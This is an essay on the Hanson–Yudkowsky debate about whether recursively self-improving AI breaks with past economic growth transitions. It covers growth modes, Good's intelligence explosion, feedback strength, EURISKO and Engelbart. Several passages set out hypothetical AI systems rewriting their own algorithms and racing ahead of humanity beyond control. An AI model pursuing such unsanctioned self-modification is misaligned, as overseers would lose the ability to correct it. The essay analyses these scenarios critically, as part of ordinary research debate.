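# Improving the Improver: Does AI Have a Feedback Loop That Earlier Growth Transitions Lacked?

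## What does it mean to improve the improver?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at finding further improvements. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the idea since the 1960s. It also bears on economics, because world economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, with farming and then with industry, and some forecasters expect AI to bring another speed-up of similar size. Others object that farming and industry came from the ideas of human brains that stayed the same, whereas AI research works on the thing that does the research. If they are right, the earlier speed-ups are a weak guide to the next one.

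An improver here is whatever finds improvements, whether a brain, a research community or an AI system. People use "improving the improver" to mean at least three different activities, and the objection concerns only one of them.

### Growth modes

Most of the numbers in the dispute come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a 1998 paper by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, revised in 2000. Hanson looked for a simple curve to fit estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, over the last two million years. There are no economic statistics for nearly all of that period, but people lived close to subsistence, so Hanson followed the economic historian Brad De Long in calculating output from population estimates. The series has 54 data points, few of them from before farming.

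A short sequence of exponential curves, each with its own doubling time, fitted the series well. Each curve represents a growth mode, a long period in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. A growth transition is the change from one mode to a much faster one. Hanson tried one version that adds the curves together and another, which he preferred, with an extra parameter for each transition that sets how sharply growth shifts from the old mode to the new one.

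| Growth mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

(The simple sum also has a fourth curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, between farming and industry. Hanson found it hard to interpret.)

The two figures for industry differ because they describe different stages of the transition. The 6.3-year figure is the pace the economy would settle into once the transition was over, and the 15-year figure is roughly the pace Hanson could observe when he wrote. In the preferred version, the move from farming to industry is slow and still under way in 2000, and the new part of the economy outweighs the old part only from about 2020.

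Hanson suggests that a slow economy speeds up when some process already growing quickly inside it becomes large enough to determine the growth rate of the whole. Most fast-growing sectors never do this, because the size of the economy around them eventually limits their growth. His tentative candidate for the process behind industrial growth was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the economy as a whole took around a century to double.

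Hanson then asked what another transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the preferred version, farming doubled the economy about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. He got a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging. This is by far the slowest mode and the only one in which minds themselves changed, though they changed through natural selection rather than their own design. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be about 67 million times larger after a year.

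Three ratios are a very small sample, and the answers may be close by luck. The simple sum gives a much wider spread, from under three weeks to four years. Hanson said the forecast holds only if faster modes are possible and the next transition is like the last ones, and wrote in the abstract of the final version that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Hanson restated the forecast for engineers in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, where he said that machine intelligence at or above the human level could bring about the change. In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduced, he estimated that growth would speed up 60- to 250-fold, so that the economy would double in a week to a month instead of every 15 years. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives three months and three weeks. Starting from the 6.3-year figure gives about a week to a month.)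 His more recent wording, which a critic reproduced in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, is less specific. He expects the economy to start doubling every few months or faster at some time in the next few centuries, with AI as the most likely cause.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted world product since 10,000 BC with a single accelerating curve instead of a series of modes. The growth rate on this curve rises with the size of the economy, by a little under half for each doubling of output by his estimate. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, in a median year of 2047, which he reads as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and not as a literal prediction. Such dates call for caution, since a similar curve that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 reached infinity on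 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, thinks that continuous acceleration fits the past reasonably well but is far from confident of it, and he points out that either reading leaves room for explosive growth this century. The choice between them matters less to the objection about improvers than one might expect, because both kinds of curve summarise what people with human brains achieved.

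### Good's argument

The idea that a machine might break with this record predates the curves. The statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

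Quotations often stop there, but *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* includes the rest of Good's sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good gave no reason to think that the gains in intelligence would not shrink from one generation of machines to the next. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, restates Good's argument as a chain of generations, each of which creates more intelligent machines. Such a chain can continue forever and still produce little total improvement if each generation improves on the last by less than the one before.

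Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this to be the central problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A burst of neutrons in the pile died away if each neutron gave rise to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grew with each round if the average was above one. The counterpart in AI research is feedback strength, or how much further improvement each improvement brings. If every gain makes possible another half its size, the gains add up to twice the first one, but if every gain makes possible another that is 10% larger, the total keeps growing until something outside the process intervenes.

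The reactor also shows that the length of each round matters. Its multiplication factor was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, the same factor would have doubled the count every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that had to wait for a new chip factory before each gain would improve more slowly than one that could gain by editing its own software, even if the gain per round were identical. Yudkowsky offered the reactor only as an illustration, and it should not count as evidence about AI.

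### Tools, numbers and quality

Suppose a laboratory has one scientist, who makes one useful discovery a year. It could buy her a better microscope, hire a second scientist who is just as good, or, if anyone knew how, make her more intelligent. If each of these changes would double output to two discoveries a year, nobody could tell from the output alone which one the laboratory had chosen.

A microscope, a second scientist and a cleverer scientist add to research in different ways. Researcher quality is how much one researcher finds in a given time with given tools, so only the cleverer scientist changes it. The microscope helps with studying small things. The second scientist needs a salary and a bench, and may spend part of the year duplicating the first one's work. The cleverer scientist does better on every problem and with every instrument, and may think of an experiment that two ordinary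 scientists would have missed.

The three also differ in how one year's discoveries contribute to the next year's work. If the laboratory studies optics, its discoveries can improve its microscopes. Hanson described such loops in a 2008 blog debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). One type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second, and the chain of aid can run in a circle. If the laboratory studies crops, its discoveries feed more people, some of whom become scientists. Cold Takes attributes thousands of years of growth to a loop of this kind, running from ideas to output to people and back to ideas. If the laboratory studies the scientist's own brain, its discoveries can improve the scientist, who then makes the next discoveries about brains sooner.

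Both sides of the debate agree that feedback itself is not new. The alleged novelty of AI is a strong feedback loop through quality. Yudkowsky distinguishes the object level, the things being improved, from the meta level, the process that improves them. He calls a part of that process a protected level if the process's products don't change it. His main example is the human brain.

The three roles are harder to tell apart with AI, because software can fill any of them. A language model that checks a human researcher's code is a tool. A thousand copies of it that run experiments by themselves are additional researchers. A new model that learns more from each experiment than the old one did is a better researcher. A model that only thinks faster also counts as a better researcher, because it finds more in a given time, even if its thinking is no deeper. One new release can make all three changes,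 and a single figure for how much research has sped up won't show how much each contributed.

Adding more minds could have drastic effects even if none of them were smarter than people are now. Yudkowsky cites an earlier model by Hanson of an economy that can turn computers into skilled labour by running software copies of scanned human brains. Hanson concluded that such an economy would double in a matter of months. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes a general economic speed-up from an intelligence explosion, which is recursive self-improvement whose gains speed up instead of fading, and which the 2008 debaters called FOOM. But his notion of self-improvement is broad. It includes an AI that rewrites its code or writes a successor, and also one that earns money to buy more server time, although buying server time looks more like hiring than like becoming smarter.

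### The claim in four steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument that AI breaks with past growth comes to this:

1. The earlier growth transitions changed what minds knew, what they worked with and how many of them there were.
2. They left the minds themselves unchanged.
3. AI research can raise the quality of the minds that do AI research.
4. So growth after AI need not resemble growth after farming or industry.

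Yudkowsky's 2013 paper includes a similar idea in its summary of the case for an intelligence explosion. He writes that agriculture, science and computers all produced returns, but humans could not reinvest them in bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms in the brain's circuitry. An AI could make all three kinds of investment.

Steps 1 and 2 are about history. The first is hardly in doubt, because farmers had seed, ploughs and far more children than foragers did. The second is less certain than it sounds, partly because humans kept evolving after farming began. Much also depends on whether "mind" means only the brain or also includes the language, arithmetic and habits of thought learned from other people. Someone who counts those as part of the mind will say that people have improved the improver many times in history.

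Step 3 is about AI, and its weak point is that it claims only that people or AI systems can build a machine better at AI research than the present ones. A growth forecast also depends on how large the improvement is, how soon it comes, and whether the quality of researchers was what held research back. For example, a laboratory that spends most of its year waiting for cultures to grow gains little from a cleverer scientist.

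Step 4 is an inference about which reference class to use, meaning the set of past cases from which a forecaster predicts a new one. Hanson's reference class is the handful of earlier transitions. If AI differs from all of them in a way that affects growth, his two-week doubling time loses much of its support. But the four steps do not provide a replacement or establish whether it should be longer or shorter, which would require knowing the feedback strength. Someone who accepts all four steps could still expect less from AI than Hanson does. Yudkowsky's own list of possibilities includes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only a little more than one.

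## Why did Yudkowsky argue in 2008 that self-improving AI breaks with the past?

Yudkowsky made the argument in reply to Hanson's work on growth modes. He began it in a blog post on 23 June 2008, *Optimization and the Singularity*, and filled in most of the rest that November and December. (The post appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate book as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".) He had held the idea since at least 1998, when he complained, in an exchange that Hanson quoted, that all of Hanson's examples assumed roughly constant intelligence. He wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had improved hardware but not brains.

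### Small targets in a large space

Hanson measured history by population and output. Yudkowsky wanted to measure design work instead, which he described as optimization, the ability to hit small targets in a large search space. If someone put a car's parts together at random, hardly any of the possible arrangements would carry a passenger as well as the original car did. The possible arrangements are the search space, and the few good vehicles are the target. The less likely a design is to turn up by chance, the more optimization power it takes to produce.

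Yudkowsky argued that natural selection and human thought both produce designs, but at very different speeds. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Other animals' brains add few designs, because a beaver can't work out how to build a beehive and whatever it learns is lost when it dies. People can design almost anything, and language and writing let their designs accumulate.

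The improver had already changed once, from natural selection to brains. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who has only ever seen evolution and is now watching early hominids. The sceptic knows that evolution takes millions of years to produce good designs and sees no reason why brains should be any quicker, but his evidence, though sound, is only about evolution.

Yudkowsky never gave optimization power a unit, whereas Hanson's series, though thin, was numerical. Yudkowsky thought economists had trouble measuring how many discoveries it takes to make another one because no two discoveries are alike, and his own account has the same difficulty.

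### The protected level

A mutation that gives a butterfly better wings changes the starting point for later mutations, but mutation and selection work as before. Similarly, a discovery in physics makes other discoveries easier to reach, but physicists' brains work as they always did. In the debate, the part that stays the same is called the protected level, which is natural selection for genes and the brain for science. Yudkowsky compared the process to someone jumping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, so the jumper progresses faster and faster with the same legs.

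This also gave him an explanation for the growth transitions. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he argued that farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and so to writing, and that food surpluses led to cities and specialists. He doubted that a hundred times as many people did a hundred times as much useful thinking. He thought one person who spent a lifetime on a subject was a bigger gain than a hundred farmers who thought about it now and then. He presented all this as his interpretation and offered no measurements.

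Yudkowsky conceded that the protection had never been complete. Cells, DNA and sexual recombination all changed how natural selection itself works, and writing and science changed how people think. He thought such changes were rare, and so powerful that each began a new epoch. But he thought the human ones were shallow compared with the brain. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, did not make its discoverer think in accordance with it. No training turns an arbitrary person into Einstein, and telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment achieves little.

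Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example shows that scientific method is useless without something like a human brain, but it is no evidence that a human brain gains relatively little from method, which his argument also requires. One reader of the post objected that the brain does change, since blind people learn to echolocate and the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, grows in taxi drivers. The brain's wiring does change, but the argument requires only that the rules by which the brain rewires itself have stayed the same.

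A self-improving AI would also have fixed levels, first its machine code and eventually the laws of physics. Yudkowsky argued that neither of these does the designing, and that every part of the system that did the improving could itself be improved, which had not been true of any earlier improver.

Yudkowsky concluded that Hanson should have plotted products against the optimization power that went into making them, rather than against time. As long as that power is roughly constant, the two graphs have much the same shape, and an old trend is a fair guide. If the products start adding to the power, the graph against time bends sharply, even if each unit of power still yields as much as before.

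Yudkowsky compared two possible inventions. One was a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. These would only slightly affect the protected level, and he could believe that the economy's doubling time would then fall by about half, to something like seven years, though he gave no calculation for this figure. The other was an AI that could redesign itself, and he saw no reason to limit it to a doubling time of a month. He thought a forecast of one month for both would be much too short for the drugs and much too long for the AI. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, made without knowing which invention would come next.

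### Five levels and a loop

Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement", divides the meta level more finely. People build a bridge using knowledge of gravity, which they found through the scientific method, which they invented with brains built by natural selection. Yudkowsky split this chain into five levels and summarized how each had behaved up to then. Hanson and Yudkowsky reproduce both the levels and the summary.

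| Level | What it covers | Its course in human history, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the mind: natural selection for people, programmers for an early AI | Roughly constant |
| Cognitive | The mind's own algorithms; in people, the neural circuitry | Built up over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out, such as scientific method | Grew partly by feeding on itself, with some major leaps |
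| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Roughly exponential |
| Object | Particular jobs, such as building a bridge | Exponential, with a rate that itself seems to rise in the long run |

He called the boundaries semi-arbitrary, and in a postscript he partly withdrew the fourth row. He thought production had clearly grown exponentially, but he was not sure that people had learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before then.

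Most of these levels already fed into one another. Farming, an object-level skill, supported more specialists, who added to knowledge and metaknowledge. But nothing people made fed back into the top two levels in the table.

Suppose someone asks a capable AI to write a chess program. The AI uses its knowledge and algorithms to write the program, and is itself unchanged afterwards. Then someone asks it for a better way of storing and retrieving memories. This is also a programming job, but the AI's own memory runs on the method it has been asked to improve. If it finds a better method, it can install it and start the next job with a better memory. The AI's ordinary work, which was the bottom level, now includes building its own mind, which was the top level.

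Yudkowsky complained that many people denied that self-improving AI was anything new, saying that humanity was already improving itself. He thought they should admit that inventing agriculture, and using it to support more inventors, is a different activity from rewriting one's own source code before arguing about whether the two have similar effects. The term "recursive self-improvement" has since become broader. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where humans still do almost all of the work, which Yudkowsky's 2008 account would mostly have classed as ordinary engineering.

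### The bond and the equation

Yudkowsky explained the effect of the loop with a bond. An investor who owns a bond that pays $10 a year, and who spends each payment, has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. The total depends only on the time, so y = f(t), and in this case y = mt, where m is the yearly payment. If the investor uses each payment to buy more bonds, the income depends on how much has already accumulated. Yudkowsky wrote this as a change from

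y = f(t)

to

dy/dt = f(y),

where dy/dt is the rate at which y grows. With f(y) = my the solution is y = e^(mt), which is compound interest. A straight line has become an exponential curve, although the bonds themselves are no better than before.

He added that he did not think anyone could solve such equations to get "anything like a description of a self-improving AI". He included them to show why he didn't expect past trends to continue.

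Hanson and others pointed out that many things already feed back into themselves, so Yudkowsky proposed a test in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond paying $500 a year has used earnings to raise earnings, but only to $100,500. The test for a real loop is to give the person an extra $10,000 and see whether their income keeps rising as a result. It will if they habitually invest half of any extra money, but not if they buy one small bond a year regardless.

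He then applied the test to computer chips. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, but Yudkowsky guessed that this feedback had only a small effect on the pace of progress. If Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, he estimated, the doubling time of Moore's law would lengthen from eighteen months to perhaps nineteen, and computers from 2018 would shorten it to perhaps seventeen. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought that a cluster of old machines could do it, though he had never worked at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected.

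If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, each doubling of chip speed would also double the speed of their thinking. The first doubling would take eighteen months, the second nine months and the third four and a half, and the whole infinite series would be over in three years. In reality, physical limits would stop it long before that. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and not even very interesting, because it makes minds faster without making them smarter. It still passes the test, because engineers given chips six doublings ahead of their own would make progress 64 times as fast.

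### A compiler that improves itself

Some programs could already work on themselves in 2008, and none of them had exploded. *Recursion, Magic* explains why with two examples.

The first is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. A compiler is also a program, so it can compile itself, but this usually speeds it up only once. The new compiler runs faster but follows the same rules, so when it compiles itself again, it produces the same code.

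Yudkowsky then considered a compiler that has more possible speed-ups to search through than it has time for. Now a faster compiler would also be a better one, because it would get further through the search before time ran out. Suppose that the first round makes it 20% faster, and that the speed-up it can find is proportional to the amount of searching it does. (He admitted that the second assumption was unrealistic.) In the second round it does 1.2 times as much searching and finds a speed-up of 1.2 × 20%, or 24%. In the third it finds 1.24 × 20%, or 24.8%, and in the fourth 24.96%. Each round adds only a fifth of what the round before it added, so the total is

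20% + 4% + 0.8% + 0.16% + … = 25%.

The compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than it was at the start, however many times it compiles itself, because the feedback strength is only 0.2.

### EURISKO

The second example is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around the start of the 1980s. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever made. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to design integrated circuits and fleets for a war game called Traveller, and it became champion of the game without having played a human before. It also had heuristics for inventing heuristics, which it could apply to themselves. For instance, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes.

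In this respect EURISKO had a tighter loop than people do, since it could change the rules by which it changed its rules. But it stalled because its improvements led to too few further improvements, even with Lenat weeding out bad heuristics. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. EURISKO changed its rules either blindly or by simple procedures, and most changes made that way lead nowhere. A self-improver needs both access to its own workings and enough design skill to use that access, and EURISKO's skill was far below human level.

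Lenat drew a different lesson. In his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson reported that Lenat concluded that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of the system. Lenat went on to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky thought this hopeless because the entries were only words without the right algorithms underneath. If Lenat was right, an AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be working on the less important part of the problem, and its progress would still be limited by how fast it could learn about the world. One stalled program isn't enough evidence to decide which of them was right.

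Yudkowsky saw another case of weak feedback in the computer mouse, which Douglas Engelbart's team invented as part of a set of tools for building better tools.

### Flat line or explosion

Yudkowsky's most contested prediction, drawn from cases like these, was that a system that feeds its improvements back into itself should either flatline or go FOOM. Anything in between would require passing through an "extremely narrow" keyhole. A new AI, like EURISKO, would stall if left to itself. Human programmers would keep pushing it along, with no benefit from the loop, until its own improvements were large enough to set off others. After that, he expected it to race ahead of everyone else over weeks or hours, though he told Hanson that most AI designs would never take off.

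The equations don't support so sharp a division. Someone who reinvests all the income from bonds that pay 5% a year doubles their money about every 14 years, for as long as the bonds keep paying. This is neither a flat line nor an explosion. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff*, his post of 2 December, made the same point when he noted that m in the equation can take any value. Diminishing returns need not end in a flat line either. A process that follows y = √t slows down as it goes. Yudkowsky's switch turns it into dy/dt = √y, which has the growing solution y = t²/4. That curve climbs without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. (Yudkowsky told Hanson that a process with less than proportional returns would become slower after the switch, but here it ends up much faster.)

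He gave a better defence in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*. A reader had asked how he could rule out the middle if, as he admitted, he couldn't predict the curve. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's path is a different problem from estimating the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit the Earth. Most of the universe is far too hot or far too cold for people, and he thought most possible speeds of self-improvement were likewise far too slow or far too fast to fit a human timescale. This version of the claim is about the range of possible speeds and hardly depends on the shape of the curve.

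It is a reasonable guess if nothing ties an AI's speed to ours. But the same reader pointed out that people would do the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and that it would then depend for some time on the human economy to make its parts. A process that starts at a human pace and has to wait for people and factories is much more likely to pass through the middle than one whose speed is picked at random. The objection is weaker for later stages, when AI systems might do most of that work themselves, and the reader applied it only to the first year or decade.

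### The evidence from hominid evolution

The other way for the explosion to fail is for a steady rise in intelligence to take exponentially more rewriting. People often asked Yudkowsky about this possibility, and he answered with the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection had pushed on our ancestors' brains with roughly constant force, he argued, and progress did not slow. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Nor do human brains need a hundred times the computing power of chimpanzee brains. They are about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size.

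This is the argument's only evidence from actual improvements to minds, so a lot depends on it. The assumption that selection pressure stayed constant is doubtful. Yudkowsky himself suggested in the December post that selection on brain genes may have accelerated in the last few million years, and according to the outline of his 2013 paper in *New report*, selection pressures were probably increasing. If they were, progress could have stayed steady even if each step was harder than the last, because stronger selection would have made up for the added difficulty. There is also no agreed scale for judging whether the two steps between species were equal gains in intelligence.

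The case is not a random sample either. Only a species that has become intelligent can ask how hard it was, so even if nearly every line of animals gets stuck well below human level, those that ask will belong to the few lines that did not. The 2013 outline lists correcting for this bias among the problems in making an estimate.

Even a perfect record of hominid evolution would describe only blind search. Natural selection tests small changes to whatever already exists, while an engineer can understand why a design works and replace it. That should make the engineer faster, but the engineer might also soon run out of easy improvements. In 2008 Yudkowsky called it a "conceivable" loophole that deliberate redesign might have diminishing returns even though evolution had none. The 2013 outline goes further and describes the difficulty curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers as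 almost certainly different.

The evolutionary record is evidence against the idea that intelligence becomes exponentially harder to improve somewhere between an ape's brain and a human one, since even evolution's blind search covered that range in a few million years. But the record stops at the human level, and AI would have to improve past that level for an intelligence explosion to happen.

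## How did Hanson answer from the record of farming and industry?

Hanson replied the same day, 23 June 2008, with a post called "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism", reprinted in his debate book with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written that a few changes to the meta level, such as sex and science, each began an epoch in which everything went faster. Hanson took this as a testable claim about history. If it was true, the largest speed-ups should have come when the improving process itself changed.

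### The prediction and the test

Hanson sorted Yudkowsky's examples into three ranks. The highest was new improvers: natural selection, human brains with culture, and an AI able to redesign itself. The second was changes to how an existing improver works, such as cells and sex in biology or writing and science in human history. The lowest was ordinary inventions, even those that open the way to many others. On this ranking, natural selection and human culture should have brought by far the biggest jumps in the growth rate. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller jumps, and everything else smaller ones still.

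Hanson first tried the fossil record, using a list of its five most dramatic early events. In his post "Life's Story Continues" that November, Yudkowsky judged whether each of those events had changed how evolution works.

| Event | Billion years ago | Did it change how evolution works, according to Yudkowsky? |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 | A matter of taste, but yes if sex counts |
| Bacteria-like cells in long chains | 3.5 | No |
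| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 | No |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.1 | Yes, the standard example |
| Animals with many cells | 0.6 | Not much, though they opened up a huge range of new designs |

Hanson had counted perhaps two events of the second rank and none of the first, and Yudkowsky's verdicts give the same count. The arrival of human culture, which should have outdone all five events, is much less noticeable in the fossils. Because the fossil record is poor, Hanson said only that this evidence did not strongly support the ranking. The test is also weak because the events were listed for the new kinds of organism that appeared, and nobody has measured how fast anything grew before and after them.

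Hanson had better data for the last three transitions. In his series of growth modes, growth sped up about 150-fold with the first humans, 250-fold with farming and 140-fold with industry. Yudkowsky's ranking seemed to imply that the first jump should be much larger than the other two, because it introduced a new improver, while farming and industry left human brains unchanged.

The first figure compares the human economy with the size of animal brains, and there is no particular reason to treat a doubling of brain size as equal to a doubling of output. A different measure of life before humans could make the jump far larger or far smaller. The figures for farming and industry don't have this problem, because they compare one human economy with another. They show that growth can speed up more than a hundredfold, twice, without a new improver, but not how much a new improver would add.

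### What caused farming and industry?

Hanson also thought that Yudkowsky had the causes wrong. He said that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but that few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming. The oldest known writing is in fact several thousand years younger than the first farms, which makes it an even less likely cause. Hanson thought it more plausible that people slowly got better at managing plants and animals, until they knew enough to live off the plants near one place instead of wandering.

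Hanson guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists who worked somewhat as scientists do. Scientific ways of thinking had appeared in many times and places but had not been especially useful by themselves. The networks could not form until the farming economy was large and dense enough to support them.

Hanson offered these as his best guesses about questions that historians have long disputed. In a later comment he said that by "farming" he meant whatever raised the growth rate at that time. He thought professional specialization was a more promising candidate for the main cause than writing, but still found it hard to see how specialization could have been enough.

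Hanson's account of industry is also closer to Yudkowsky's than he made it sound. Yudkowsky published his five levels that December and put professional specialization under metaknowledge, next to science. If networks of specialists did start industrial growth, one of the two best-documented speed-ups came from a change in how people find things out, though not from a change in their brains.

Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into his post. He had not thought of farming when he was considering major innovations. When he did, he concluded that learning to sow seeds had no direct effect on how people make discoveries. Farming replaced well-fed foragers with a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, who perhaps thought slightly worse. Cities, specialists and writing came later, once there were surpluses to tax.

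The two men agreed that farming came before writing and helped to produce it. This meant that one of the great speed-ups had begun with an ordinary invention. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next change to the meta level to bring a speed-up if the past ones had other causes.

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in "Life's Story Continues", where he denied that he had ever ranked innovations simply by how meta they were. He argued that meta-level changes are rare, so most of history consists of one ordinary invention making the next one easier. Growth can accelerate even this way, and some ordinary inventions are huge. If history looks like this without recursion, he concluded, people should expect much more with it.

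He also explained why meta-level changes are rare. A mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two. Human societies do a little better, but they still devote too little to improving their own methods, because the benefits come late and go to everyone. The rarity of meta-level changes is therefore not evidence that they have little effect.

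This defence is reasonable, but it weakens an argument Yudkowsky made in June, when he pointed to the epochs of life and of human history to show how powerful meta-level changes are. If the growth record mostly reflects other things, it can't refute him or give him much support.

A reader in a later LessWrong thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, suggested that the deeper a change lies, the longer its effects might take to reach everyday output, so we shouldn't expect growth to speed up as soon as somebody invents writing. Such a delay is plausible for writing, which very few people could use at first. But a theory that allows a delay of any length would fit almost any record of growth, and someone who accepts the delay for writing needs a reason not to expect one for AI.

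### Counting wolves

In his other reply, "Observing Optimization" (21 November 2008), Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had measured the wrong thing. He admitted that he had never thought to derive predictions about growth rates from his theory. Hanson had surprised him when they met in Oxford by suggesting that the theory be checked against past growth curves.

His main example was a hypothetical new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy a day. The new wolves would displace the old ones, but if the supply of prey is fixed, land that used to feed 100 wolves could feed only about 91. Similarly, many human inventions were better weapons, which add nothing to the number of people a region can feed. In some industries, a machine that cuts costs by 30% brings its owner little profit, because competitors buy it too and customers get the benefit.

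Yudkowsky wanted to measure how fast new designs appear. For natural selection, he suggested measuring the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected that sex had shortened this time and raised the amount of genetic information a species can maintain despite harmful mutations. But he could not say whether the fossils should show more or fewer new species after sex evolved. Faster evolution should produce more, but sex also keeps mixing a population's genes, which helps keep it from splitting into separate species.

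He concluded that a series of growth modes could not contradict his theory. The series shows how fast output grew, but not whether any particular invention sped up later ones.

Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his concepts to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky thought that how closely a theory had to fit the data depended on the question it was used to answer. Forecasting the economy's next doubling time would require a close fit, but an easy question would not, such as whether to expect fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. He thought the question of whether AI would improve smoothly or explosively was equally easy.

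Yudkowsky was right about the wolves, because population is a poor measure of design, and biologists had given up on simple measures of evolutionary progress decades earlier. But the question about AI is very different from the one about rabbits. Its answer depends on how strong the feedback is, and Yudkowsky had no figures for that. Output is also the right measure for forecasting economic growth, which is what Hanson wanted to do. If AI made inventions come much faster but output did not follow, his forecast would still hold.

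### Engelbart's tools

In November Hanson considered a case that looked more like self-improving AI. He imagined a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools unusually good for improving one another. It keeps the improved tools to itself and uses them to make still better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such loops are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had changed the world economy's growth rate for long.

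Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at their work, including building tools. He then led a skilled team on the project for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Long before almost anyone else, he had seen what computers, the most powerful invention of the century, were for and much of what their tools would look like.

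Engelbart's team never pulled ahead of the rest of the world. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI minds, or a single one, to do what Engelbart's team could not.

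Yudkowsky replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", which Hanson and Yudkowsky also include. He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a tool can affect. Suppose Engelbart expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, because so much of their effort seems to go into struggling with the typewriter. If the typewriter takes only a tenth as much of their effort as he thinks, the gain is 2%. Most of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does by methods that nobody can see or adjust.

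The gain shrinks again because a small team makes little of what it uses. Engelbart's group bought its electricity and hardware from others and relied on their science. If a team produces 1% of the technical progress it relies on, and becomes 50% better at producing it, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky thought a gain that small would easily get lost among the other things that help or hinder a laboratory.

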